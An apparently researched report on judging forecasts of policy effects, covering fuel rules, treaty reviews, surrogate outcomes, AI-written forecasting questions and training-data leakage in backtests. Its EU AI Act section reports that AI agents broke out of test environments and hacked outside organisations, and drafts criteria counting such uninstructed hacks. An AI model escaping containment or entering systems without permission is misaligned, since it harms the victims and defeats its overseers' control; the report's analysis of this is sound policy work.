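When a forecast about a law turns out wrong, the forecaster may have misjudged the law, the economy or what later officials would do to the law. The American renewable fuel standard involved all three. Congress expanded it in 2007, and EPA issued the rule in 2010. Suppliers show compliance by holding tradable credits, and researchers used the credits' price as an upper limit on how much the standard raised wholesale fuel prices. Morgenstern reports that in 2013 and 2014 the credit price exceeded EPA's cost forecast by as much as 1,400%, although speculation probably caused some of the gap.

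Part of the error came from an economic forecast. Fraas and colleagues explain that EPA relied on a single forecast of fuel prices, in which a gallon of gasoline would cost almost twice as much as a gallon of ethanol by 2022. On that assumption, requiring ethanol would save money, but the two prices stayed close together. Anyone using the same price forecast would have made the same mistake, even with a thorough understanding of the law.

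EPA also did not allow for the delays in developing advanced biofuels and in building the equipment to sell them. Credit prices fell back after EPA announced that it would reduce the required quantities. Because of that reduction, later data reflect a weaker standard than the one EPA had analysed.

A reviewer who has the original model can separate these errors by rerunning it. In an invented example, an agency forecasts that a fuel law will add 2 cents to the price of a gallon, and it actually adds 10. Rerunning the model with the true oil price gives 6 cents, so 4 cents of the error came from the economy. Also including the later cut in the required quantities lowers the figure to 5 cents. The agency therefore misjudged the law's effect by 5 cents, less than the 8-cent gap between its forecast and the outcome.

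If an AI forecaster gives only a final figure, evaluators can't rerun the forecast with corrected assumptions. It would be better to also ask for its forecasts of the oil price, the level of compliance and the chance that officials weaken the law. Evaluators can compare these with what happened to see where an error came from.

### What treaties have achieved

Treaties have no equivalent of OMB's list of forecasts and results, but a large review of their measured effects can at least give forecasters a starting point. Hoffman and colleagues published the review in 2022, and Poirier and Hoffman summarise it in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment,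 human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many of these treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, so a small effect in a huge dataset can score higher than a large one in a small dataset.

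The review associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more harmful effects, including increases in child labour, than any other treaty. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If so, the treaty may look harmful for the same reason as the invented incident law, because governments whose records were already getting worse were keener to sign.

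The same doubt applies to the review's main advice, which is to include enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions. These mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective, but countries may accept sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, so a forecast of a treaty's effect needs to specify the date from which the effect is measured.

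Even for trade, where the evidence is best, a treaty's estimated effect depends heavily on what analysts assume would have happened without it. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers of how much membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor increases trade. The average effect was positive, but the estimates differed in size, in statistical significance and even in whether the effect was positive. One reason for the spread is that countries in the WTO often sign other trade agreements too. An analyst who ignores those agreements attributes their effects to the WTO instead of estimating what membership added to them. A forecaster could therefore find a paper to support almost any forecast of the WTO's effect.

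A treaty can also get credit for the effects of the national policies it recommends. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* separates the treaty's effect from the effects of those policies. There is good evidence that many tobacco control policies reduce smoking, but some countries might have adopted them without a treaty. The treaty's effect is only the difference it made to what countries did, which could be small even if every policy in it works.

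### Which policies get a second look

All of these results come from policies that somebody chose to study. OMB reviewed more than 1,100 major rules between 1980 and 2005. Its 47 cases, not all of which were major, are less than a tenth of the total for the period they cover. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, had already found that EPA's rules were rarely assessed after the fact. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts to find cases. Several thought that detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers often couldn't find any.

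Agencies have little reason to check their past forecasts. As Harrington and colleagues point out, reviews use limited resources and may embarrass the agency, so independent researchers have done most of the detailed ones. Their independence is only partial, since EPA helped fund the 1999 study and one of its authors was on leave from a senior EPA post.

Researchers tend to study rules that have good data. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern the acid rain trading programme, because power plants report detailed figures and the permits have a market price. Rules that use such economic incentives are a tiny fraction of all regulation but made up 8 of the 25 rules in the 1999 study, and at least seven of those eight cost less than forecast. A more typical set of rules might therefore show less overestimation of costs. Resources for the Future tried to avoid this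 problem by studying entire classes of rules, but data problems forced it to choose among researchers' proposals instead.

A set of past policies used to test AI would have the same biases. It would contain many policies with good data and interesting results, so an AI that did well on them might do worse on an ordinary rule that nobody has studied.

It would also contain few policies that governments abandoned early. OMB included only rules whose effects researchers had estimated after at least several years in force, which excluded a workplace ergonomics rule that Congress overturned in 2001. Within three years, without the rule, the actual improvement was more than 50% larger than the regulator had forecast the rule would bring over ten years. This shows only that the regulator's baseline was badly wrong. OMB took it as strong evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive, but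 conditions might have improved even faster with the rule in force.

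## What can stand in for an effect that will not be known for years?

If a policy's effect will take too long to appear, a question writer can settle the forecast with something known sooner, such as an early measurement or whether a company complied. These quick substitutes are easy to check but mostly don't measure the effect. A later study measures it, but the scoring has to allow for the study's margin of error.

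The European Union's AI Act is a current example. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. A legislator elsewhere considering copying these rules would want to know what difference they make.

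### Five substitutes

Compliance milestones are the furthest from the effect. One example is "Will the Commission open a formal investigation of OpenAI by 31 January 2027?" *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The answer will show whether the regulator acted, but not how well developers comply or whether anyone is safer. The European Commission says on its AI Act help desk that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers where those are not enough. If the office has fined nobody by 2029, developers may have complied, or the office may not have looked hard enough.

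An early indicator is a measurement that should change before the outcome does, such as the share of simulated escape attempts that a developer's test environment blocks. It can show that the first step in the law's intended chain of effects happened, but the later steps may still fail.

An official statistic for a fixed date, such as the number of serious incidents in 2031, can measure the outcome itself, but it does not show what would have happened without the policy.

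The estimate from a named later study can stand in for the effect, because the study has to estimate the missing outcome. That estimate is only as reliable as the study's data and comparison group.

Finally, a panel of experts or an AI judge can give a verdict on any effect, even one that nobody has measured. The verdict determines the scores, but a different panel might have decided the other way, as OMB and Harrington and colleagues did about the pesticide ban on peanut farms. Forecasters also score best by predicting the panel's opinion, even if they disagree with it. The AI Act has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, but its job is to support the AI Office's enforcement. It would be assessing work it had advised on if it were asked whether enforcement worked.

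### When an early measure can replace a late one

Medical researchers have the same problem, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. They often use a surrogate, an early measure that takes the place of the late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the example of tumour size in place of mortality in cancer studies, and adapt the method to economic policy. It has three steps:

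1. In past data, find the average late outcome Y for each value of the early measure S. Call this μ(S).
2. Measure S with the policy and without it, ideally in an experiment.
3. Subtract the average of μ(S) without the policy from the average of μ(S) with it. The result is the predicted effect on Y.

The method depends on a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Once an analyst knows the early measure, knowing whether the policy applied must add no information about the late outcome. The policy must therefore affect the late outcome only through the early measure.

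In an invented example, a city restricts wood stoves, and air pollution falls by 10 units. In past data, each one-unit drop in pollution went with 0.3 fewer deaths a year, so using pollution as a proxy gives a prediction of 3 fewer deaths a year. But some households can't afford other heating, and their cold homes cause 1 extra death a year, so the true effect is 2 fewer deaths. Air measurements can't reveal the extra death because air pollution didn't cause it.

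Scoring against the proxy would give a perfect score to a forecaster who overlooked the cold homes and answered 3, and a squared error of 1 to one who foresaw them and answered 2. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Prentice's condition can fail even if every home stays warm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the condition requires that the early and late measures share no hidden causes. Polluted districts may be poor, and poverty shortens lives. If a third of the 0.3 deaths per unit of pollution reflects poverty, removing 10 units prevents 2 deaths rather than 3.

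Athey and colleagues deal with paths that a single measure misses by combining several early measures into one prediction, the surrogate index. If the city also recorded indoor temperatures, the index could pick up the cold homes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two more assumptions that the method needs: nothing hidden confounds the policy's effects, and the link between early and late measures is the same in the past data as in the new case. The second is doubtful for AI, because the link between failed safety tests and real incidents in 2024 may not hold for the models of 2029.

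The method can work well under good conditions. In a job-training experiment at several sites in California, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than if they had waited for the nine-year data, because the prediction leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

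Online platforms have the most practice with surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed at a workshop that early and late effects are usually in the same direction. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks of testing as after two months. The size of an effect is less stable. One change at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, and when the music service Pandora varied its number of advertisements, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. A surrogate may therefore be good enough to score a forecast that a policy will help, but not a forecast that it will help by 20%.

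Early effects do sometimes reverse. Facebook switched off some of the quality filters in its ranking formula, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, and after two years they were less active.

Governments have much less experimental evidence to learn from than these companies. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users typically runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, yet Sigerson and colleagues say that few platforms have enough long experiments to learn good surrogates from. Nobody has run even one long experiment on rules for AI developers. An analyst would have to use non-experimental records to learn how surrogates relate to long-term effects. When researchers compared methods that do this with a 21-month experiment at Pandora, the methods were often biased and sometimes got the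 direction of the effect wrong. The workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

### A law that works can raise the count

For a law that makes developers report incidents, the obvious early indicator is the number of reports, but it can rise even when incidents fall. In an invented example, developers would have 200 serious incidents a year without the law and disclose half of them, so the agency would hear of 100. With the law, they have 160 and disclose 80%, so the agency hears of 128. Incidents have fallen by 20% but reports have risen by 28%, so scoring forecasts by the number of reports would reward a forecaster who wrongly predicted that the law would backfire.

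The AI Act could produce the same pattern. Most of the developers concerned have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, so developers who search harder will find more incidents. The Code could also reduce the number of reports, because it lets a developer combine several similar incidents into one report if they happen within the reporting deadline. That deadline ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

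Auditors could search a random sample of developers' system logs from before and after the law for the same signs of an incident. This would be a better indicator because it wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but it would require developers to have kept the older logs.

### Waiting for a study

If a later study settles the question, its sampling error makes every forecaster look worse. Let f be the forecast, τ the true effect and s the study's estimate, which equals τ plus noise. If the study is unbiased and has standard error SE, the expected squared error is

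E[(f − s)²] = (f − τ)² + SE².

The first term on the right is the forecaster's true squared error. The second comes entirely from the study, so an evaluator has to subtract it.

Suppose an AI forecasts that a reporting law will cut incidents by 20%, and a study finds a cut of 12% with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. The observed squared error is 8² = 64. Subtracting the study's sampling variance, 7.5² or about 56, leaves 8, which corresponds to a true error of just under 3 points. But a forecast of 15% would get 9 − 56 = −47, which is impossible for a squared error. The correction is right on average over many policies but can give impossible values for individual ones.

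When two forecasters answer the same questions, the same amount comes off both scores, so the correction doesn't change their order. It matters when measuring how accurate one forecaster is, or when comparing forecasters whose questions were settled by studies of different precision. Noise can still put the wrong forecaster first on a single policy. If the law's true effect is a 12% cut, a forecast of 10% is better than one of 20%, but this study would score the 20% forecast as better about a third of the time.

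The same noise affects yes-or-no questions, where it is harder to see. Even someone who knew for certain that the law cuts incidents by 12% should give only about a 60% probability that this study will find a cut of more than 10%.

The standard error also doesn't include bias. If the study's method overstates cuts by 5 points, a forecast of 17% has the best expected score, even after subtracting SE². Forecasters who know the method will learn to include that bias in their forecasts.

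There will often be several studies, and they may disagree as much as the estimates of the WTO's effect on trade do. If one study finds a cut of 20% and another a cut of 2%, each with a standard error of 4 points, their average is 11%. A formula that assumes both studies measure the same thing gives the average a standard error of 2.8 points, but chance alone would rarely produce an 18-point gap. Taking the gap into account raises the standard error to about 9 points and increases the amount to be subtracted from 8 to 81.

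The question writer has to choose both the measure and the rule for combining studies in advance. Cancelling questions whenever studies disagree is risky because it leaves only the policies whose effects are easy to measure.

The same goes for the study's method. Before the data exist, the question should name the research team, the data, the comparison group, the period and the formula. Ideally the team also publishes its code and runs it on made-up data to find any decisions it has overlooked. But later events can spoil the chosen method, for instance if the comparison countries pass the same law. The team can then publish a second estimate using a better method, but the original estimate should still settle the question.

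Official reviews have legal deadlines, which makes them convenient for resolving forecasts, but they may not estimate a policy's effect. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, which gives the text of the AI Act as it stood in April 2026, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, publish a review of the whole Act by August 2029 and assess its enforcement by August 2031. The article requires attention to matters such as staffing, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, but not an estimate of what would have happened without the Act. The Commission would also be evaluating its own work. A question about the Act's effect therefore needs a study commissioned for the purpose.

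### Resolution criteria for the AI Act

The table gives a full set of criteria for one effect of the Act. The outcome is the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic had in the summer of 2026. The limit of 10²⁵ operations is the amount of training compute above which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | By what percentage does the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk change the number of organisations that such models hack without instruction? |
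| Alternative | Developers have the same duties, but the Commission has no power to demand information, order changes or impose fines, as in the year before 2 August 2026. |
| Models | All models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the developer or, if it gives no figure, the research team's published estimate. |
| Hack | A model enters an outside organisation's computer systems without permission, and nobody told it to attack that organisation. Hacks during testing count. Each organisation counts once per period for each group of developers. |
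| Periods | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, and 2 August 2027 to 1 August 2028 (UTC). |
| Groups | Developers that offered such a model in the EU on 1 August 2026, and developers that offered one only elsewhere. Nobody changes group or joins later. |
| Resolver | A university team, named when the question opens. It searches the same public sources in the same way for both groups and both periods. |
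| Estimate | Divide the EU group's second count by its first. Do the same for the other group. Divide the EU ratio by the other ratio and subtract 1. If any count is zero, first add 0.5 to all four. |
| Deadline | 30 June 2029. If the team has published nothing, a second named team has until 31 December 2029 to apply the same method. After that the question is void. |
| Forecast | The 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the team's estimate. |

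If hacks by the EU group rose from 20 to 24 while hacks by the other group rose from 10 to 15, the estimate would be 1.2 / 1.5 − 1, a cut of 20%.

Much of the question's wording closes loopholes. It counts organisations instead of reports, so the result doesn't depend on whether reports are combined or on the confidentiality rules for what developers send to the AI Office. It includes tests to avoid a legal dispute. The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. If the question covered only breaches of the Act, a court might have to settle that dispute before the forecasts could be scored.

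The question is also about the power to enforce, not any particular use of it. Otherwise forecasters could argue about whether enforcement began with the private dialogues, with the AI Office's first formal requests for information, or with a future fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August 2026. Fixing the groups in advance keeps a developer in the EU group even if it later leaves the European market to escape the rules.

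Better wording can't fix every problem. Enforcement may expose more hacks among developers in the EU group. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, and any answer that becomes public will raise the count. The team could run a second count limited to hacks that the victims announced first. Developers also knew the enforcement date long in advance. If they made their models safer during the first period, the estimate will miss that part of the effect.

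The comparison group is the weakest part. The formula assumes that without enforcement, hacks would have grown at the same rate in both groups. That is doubtful, because the EU group includes OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents may be spreading much faster than those of developers outside the EU market. A new American law could also affect mainly the EU group. Developers outside that group might copy European safeguards, which would make the Act look less effective.

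Even if none of this went wrong, there would be too few hacks for a precise estimate. The summer's incidents at the two companies involved four outside organisations. Suppose the team found far more hacked organisations, with 20 in each period for the EU group and 10 in each period for the other group. The estimate would then be no change, with a 95% range from a cut of two thirds to nearly a threefold rise. Narrowing the range to about 20% either way would take roughly 400 hacked organisations in each group and period.

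A question about the share of new models that come with a published safety summary would be easier to answer. With 60 models in each group and period, about half of them with a summary, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change. But this share is only an early indicator, because developers could publish many more summaries without preventing any hacks.

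### AI as question writer and resolver

Writing criteria like these is slow, and scoring AI forecasters takes hundreds of questions, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that starts from news articles and company forecasts. One AI agent researches the topic and proposes rough questions, and another adds precise resolution criteria. Further agents check whether each question is difficult enough, unambiguous and possible to settle automatically. The system wrote 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

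Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then searched the web for the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. An expert forecaster checked 100 questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each.

| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question should be annulled | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
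| AI resolver got it wrong | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them, so the AI's questions were at least comparable. Other expert forecasters were a little harsher, judging 12 of 149 questions so ambiguous or flawed that they were unlikely to resolve successfully.

Two of the three faulty questions relied on sources that never published the required data. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports the same fault in the company's own trials, where AI assumed that data existed when it didn't and wrote ambiguous criteria. The company gives no error rate. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to favour human question writers, just as FutureSearch has one to favour AI. The models that Bosse and colleagues used are about a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

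Of the resolver's four errors, two were wrong answers and two were questions that it should have annulled. A forecaster who gave 5% to an event that didn't happen should get a Brier score of 0.0025, but gets 0.9025 if the resolver records that it did. Two such mistakes in every hundred questions would make this forecaster's average score worse by 0.018, nearly as much as the gap between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025. Random mistakes worsen every forecaster's score, so they distort rankings less than the scores themselves.

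Systematic mistakes are worse, because a forecaster that relies on the same kind of search as the agents would make the same mistakes and get credit for them. The agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, and with showing that something obscure had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. Gemini's agents got it wrong, because finding nothing on Google doesn't show that nothing happened. Using several copies of one model gives limited protection, since two copies with the same instructions disagreed on only 70 questions, while each disagreed with a copy given different instructions on 100 or more.

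These error rates don't carry over to policy effects. The largest group of questions (337) concerned regulatory and policy actions, but the published examples are about adoption, such as whether an agency will approve a drug or whether the EU will publish a regulation by a certain date. The instructions favor such questions because they tell the AI to put a clear, checkable answer ahead of faithfulness to the original question, and to choose one that a person could verify in about ten minutes. They suggest, for example, replacing "Will China and Taiwan go to war?" with a question about more than 10 missiles within 24 hours. This is sensible for a benchmark, but applied to the effect of the AI Act, it would probably produce a question about whether the Commission will fine someone. Bosse and colleagues leave questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" to future work.

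An AI that looked up the research team's estimate in 2029 would probably do it well, because the task is much the same as the resolver's in this experiment. But the 4.9% can't be used to estimate the error rate of an AI judge that decided for itself what the Act had achieved, which is a different task. To measure that error rate, researchers would need to test the judge on policies whose effects are already known from good trials, with the trial results hidden from it.

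## How far does training data inflate a test on past policies?

Nobody has measured how much training data inflates AI scores on past policies. But on ordinary forecasting questions, researchers who added the answers to a model's training data improved its Brier score by up to 0.06. That is about three times the gap between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025, so memorized answers could easily be mistaken for forecasting skill.

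Testing a model on past policies avoids the wait for results. In a backtest, the model forecasts events as of a past date, and the tester already has the answers. A researcher could take the 47 rules that OMB checked, ask a model to forecast each rule's effects as if it were the year of the rule, and score all the forecasts the same day. But OMB's report may be in the model's training data, so the model could be recalling the results rather than forecasting them.

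A safer test uses only outcomes from after the training cutoff, the stated end date of the model's training data. Such a test is hardly ever possible for the long-term effects of policies. If a model's cutoff is January 2026, then by December 2026 the longest forecast that can be tested this way covers less than a year. Testing five-year forecasts this way requires a model whose training data ended in 2021, which no ministry would use now. Any test of a current model on five-year effects therefore has to include years that its training data covers.

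### How the answer gets in

Training data inflates a test on past policies most directly when the model has memorized what happened. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past American economic statistics without letting it search the web. Its figures for inflation and unemployment were fairly accurate back to the Second World War. It did much worse on GDP growth, where it blended the first published figures with later revisions, even when asked for only one of them. A model that forecasts "as of 1995" may therefore use data produced years later.

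A model can also pick up a result it never read, because text written afterwards contains hints. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the association between "Enron" and "bankrupt". With a policy, the hint might be an article that calls a rule "the failed reform" without giving a figure, or a report that ten other countries copied the rule.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, so the tester has to block pages from after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that search engines' date limits are unreliable. Pages change but keep their original date, and old articles appear beside new comments and sidebars. A search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the organisation's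 Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October.

Even correctly dated pages can leak information about later events, because a present-day search engine ranks the results. A search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to dates before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Similarly, a search for old articles about workplace chemicals might put those about a chemical that later proved deadly at the top.

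Stated training cutoffs are also imprecise. Developers publish them to warn users about outdated answers, not to support backtests. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a cutoff of October 2023, and the model's first answer was that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

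A forecaster can infer some answers from the fact that a backtest contains only questions that can already be settled. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for this kind of reason.

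Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, since the news mostly covers things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers used shortcuts to get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Paleka and colleagues also estimate, subjectively, that over 90% of that set are questions nobody would have asked in advance, such as whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

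The threshold in a question about a past policy can reveal the answer. Someone who asks whether a rule will cost less than a third of the official forecast has probably seen that it did. Asking for quantiles of the cost avoids this, but the choice of outcome can still be a hint. For example, most forecasters would be suspicious if asked whether a children's rights treaty will increase child labour.

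Telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a cutoff date doesn't solve the problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave several models economic statistics and asked them to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate. One prompt set the forecast date as May 2005 and told the models to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the statistics provided. The researchers then changed the forecast date to long after the model's release and left the statistics and the instruction unchanged. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same forecasts both times, but none did. The test can't measure how much the later knowledge improved the models' accuracy.

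### Good in hindsight, poor in real time

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared a prompted backtest with real forecasts from the same model. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for American inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, before the official figures existed. For the backtest, they later made the same request as if on each day from January 2019 to April 2024, and told the model to use only information available on that day.

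Inflation was much steadier in some years than in others, so the researchers compared the model's forecasts with the Cleveland Fed's daily estimates of the current month's inflation. The table covers forecasts for the current month and uses April 2023 as the model's training cutoff, though one OpenAI page gives December 2023.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's squared error, as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's | Months when GPT-4 Turbo got the direction wrong | Months when the Cleveland Fed did |
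|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, before the cutoff | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, after the cutoff | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Real time | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

A tester who stopped at April 2023 would have concluded that a general chatbot came fairly close to a specialist model. In real time, however, the chatbot got the direction wrong more than half the time. Its forecasts for the following twelve months hardly changed, whatever inflation did.

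The strongest evidence of leakage comes from a question about inflation. When the researchers set the date to May 2021 and asked what inflation would be a year later, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the true figure of 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years.

The rest of the deterioration is harder to interpret, because even a model with no leaked knowledge would have got worse as its information aged. GPT-4 Turbo could not search the web, so by June 2025 its knowledge was about two years old, while the Cleveland Fed had fresh data every day. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so its real-time errors are a poor guide to how well current systems forecast inflation.

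### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

Testers commonly look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison cannot separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. A model knows more about the months around its cutoff than about the following year, which helps it forecast events soon after the cutoff. Its scores therefore tend to be lower for later events, even if it has memorised no outcomes. Eliseev and Seleznev describe a similar problem, which they call context bias. A model tested on the recent past has background knowledge of speeches and policies that it will lack when it forecasts the future.

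Zhang and Stadie ran the standard leakage check on questions where leakage should have been impossible. They gave five leading models questions from ForecastBench that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split each model's questions at the middle date and compared the two halves. They measured performance by how much the model's Brier score improved on the human crowd's. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the check would have flagged all four for leakage.

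The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed only because its cutoff was so recent that its questions covered a few months. When the researchers restricted all five models to those same months, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less and none was statistically significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The researchers take this as evidence that the stated cutoffs were about right, since a model with much later knowledge would have kept its gap.

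The check can also miss leakage. If the older questions were harder, memorised answers could improve the model's scores on them enough to match its scores on the newer ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone put almost no limit on the possible inflation, even assuming that leakage never makes a score worse. If a model averages 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1, so the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.90. Asking more questions doesn't narrow that range, so the tester needs information from outside the backtest.

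### Half the answer earns three quarters of the benefit

Zhang and Stadie also give a simple formula for how much a leak improves a score. Let h be the forecast that a model would have made honestly, and let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. The leak pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If w is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses, the forecast becomes

(1 − w)h + wY.

The gap between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the squared gap shrinks by (1 − w)². If b is the honest Brier score, the improvement is

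inflation = b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

Take an event that happened, to which the model would honestly have given 30%:

| Share of the signal used (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A model that uses half of the signal gets three quarters of the gain from full memorisation, so even a vague recollection can distort a test badly. If a model would average 0.15 without memorisation, using 7% of the signal on every question improves its average by 0.02, which was the gap between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025.

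The same algebra works for forecasts of amounts scored by squared error. Suppose a model that had not seen the result would forecast that a law cuts incidents by 20%, and the study used to score the forecast finds 12%. If exposure to the result in training moves the forecast halfway there, to 16%, the squared error falls from 64 to 16.

Under this formula, leakage can greatly improve a score only if the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well enough for the model to absorb it. If a model would have given 95% without leakage to an event that happened, it can gain at most 0.0025 from knowing the answer.

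Zhang and Stadie tested this by adding outcomes to a model's training data. They gave two copies of Qwen3.5, an open model, extra training that included news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. The training was the same except that one copy's articles stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. With one article per question, the Brier score of the copy trained on the outcomes improved by about 0.01 relative to the other copy. The improvement was about 0.04 with 16 articles per question and 0.063 with 64. On questions with no articles, the two copies did about equally well.

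With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the fifth of the questions where the uninformed copy did best, and 0.128 on the fifth where it did worst. The pattern weakened when the researchers sorted the questions by how unsure the human crowd had been beforehand. The most uncertain third gained 0.053, slightly less than the other two thirds. The formula overestimated the gain on the fifth where the uninformed copy did worst, because the model used a much smaller share of the signal there, so for very surprising outcomes the formula is safer as an upper limit than as an estimate.

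Zhang and Stadie did not test forecasts of policy effects, so applying their results to policy is an inference. Leakage is probably worst for famous regulations, because many of them became famous when their results surprised people. The American acid rain law is a likely example, because its cost forecasts proved wrong and researchers have studied it heavily. A model could beat the forecasters of 1990 on that law by using a small part of what researchers have written about it since.

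Training data could inflate a model's score even on a rule the model has never read about. A public 2005 OMB report found that agencies usually overestimate benefits, and a model that has learned this can lower every official benefit forecast from the 1980s and 1990s. It is fair to use the finding to forecast the effects of a new rule. But OMB based the finding on those older rules, so a backtest on them would exaggerate how well the adjustment works elsewhere.

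### Measuring the leak

If a model's training cutoff is known, one way to estimate leakage is to check whether accuracy drops suddenly at that date, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. A sudden drop suggests leakage because memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training data.

It detected the planted leaks but overstated their effect. The informed copy's performance dropped by 0.052 at the pretend cutoff, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.012 for the other copy, but the true gain from leakage averaged 0.024 per question. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no", which made the informed copy lean towards "no" on every question. That hurt its performance after the cutoff, when "yes" was more common.

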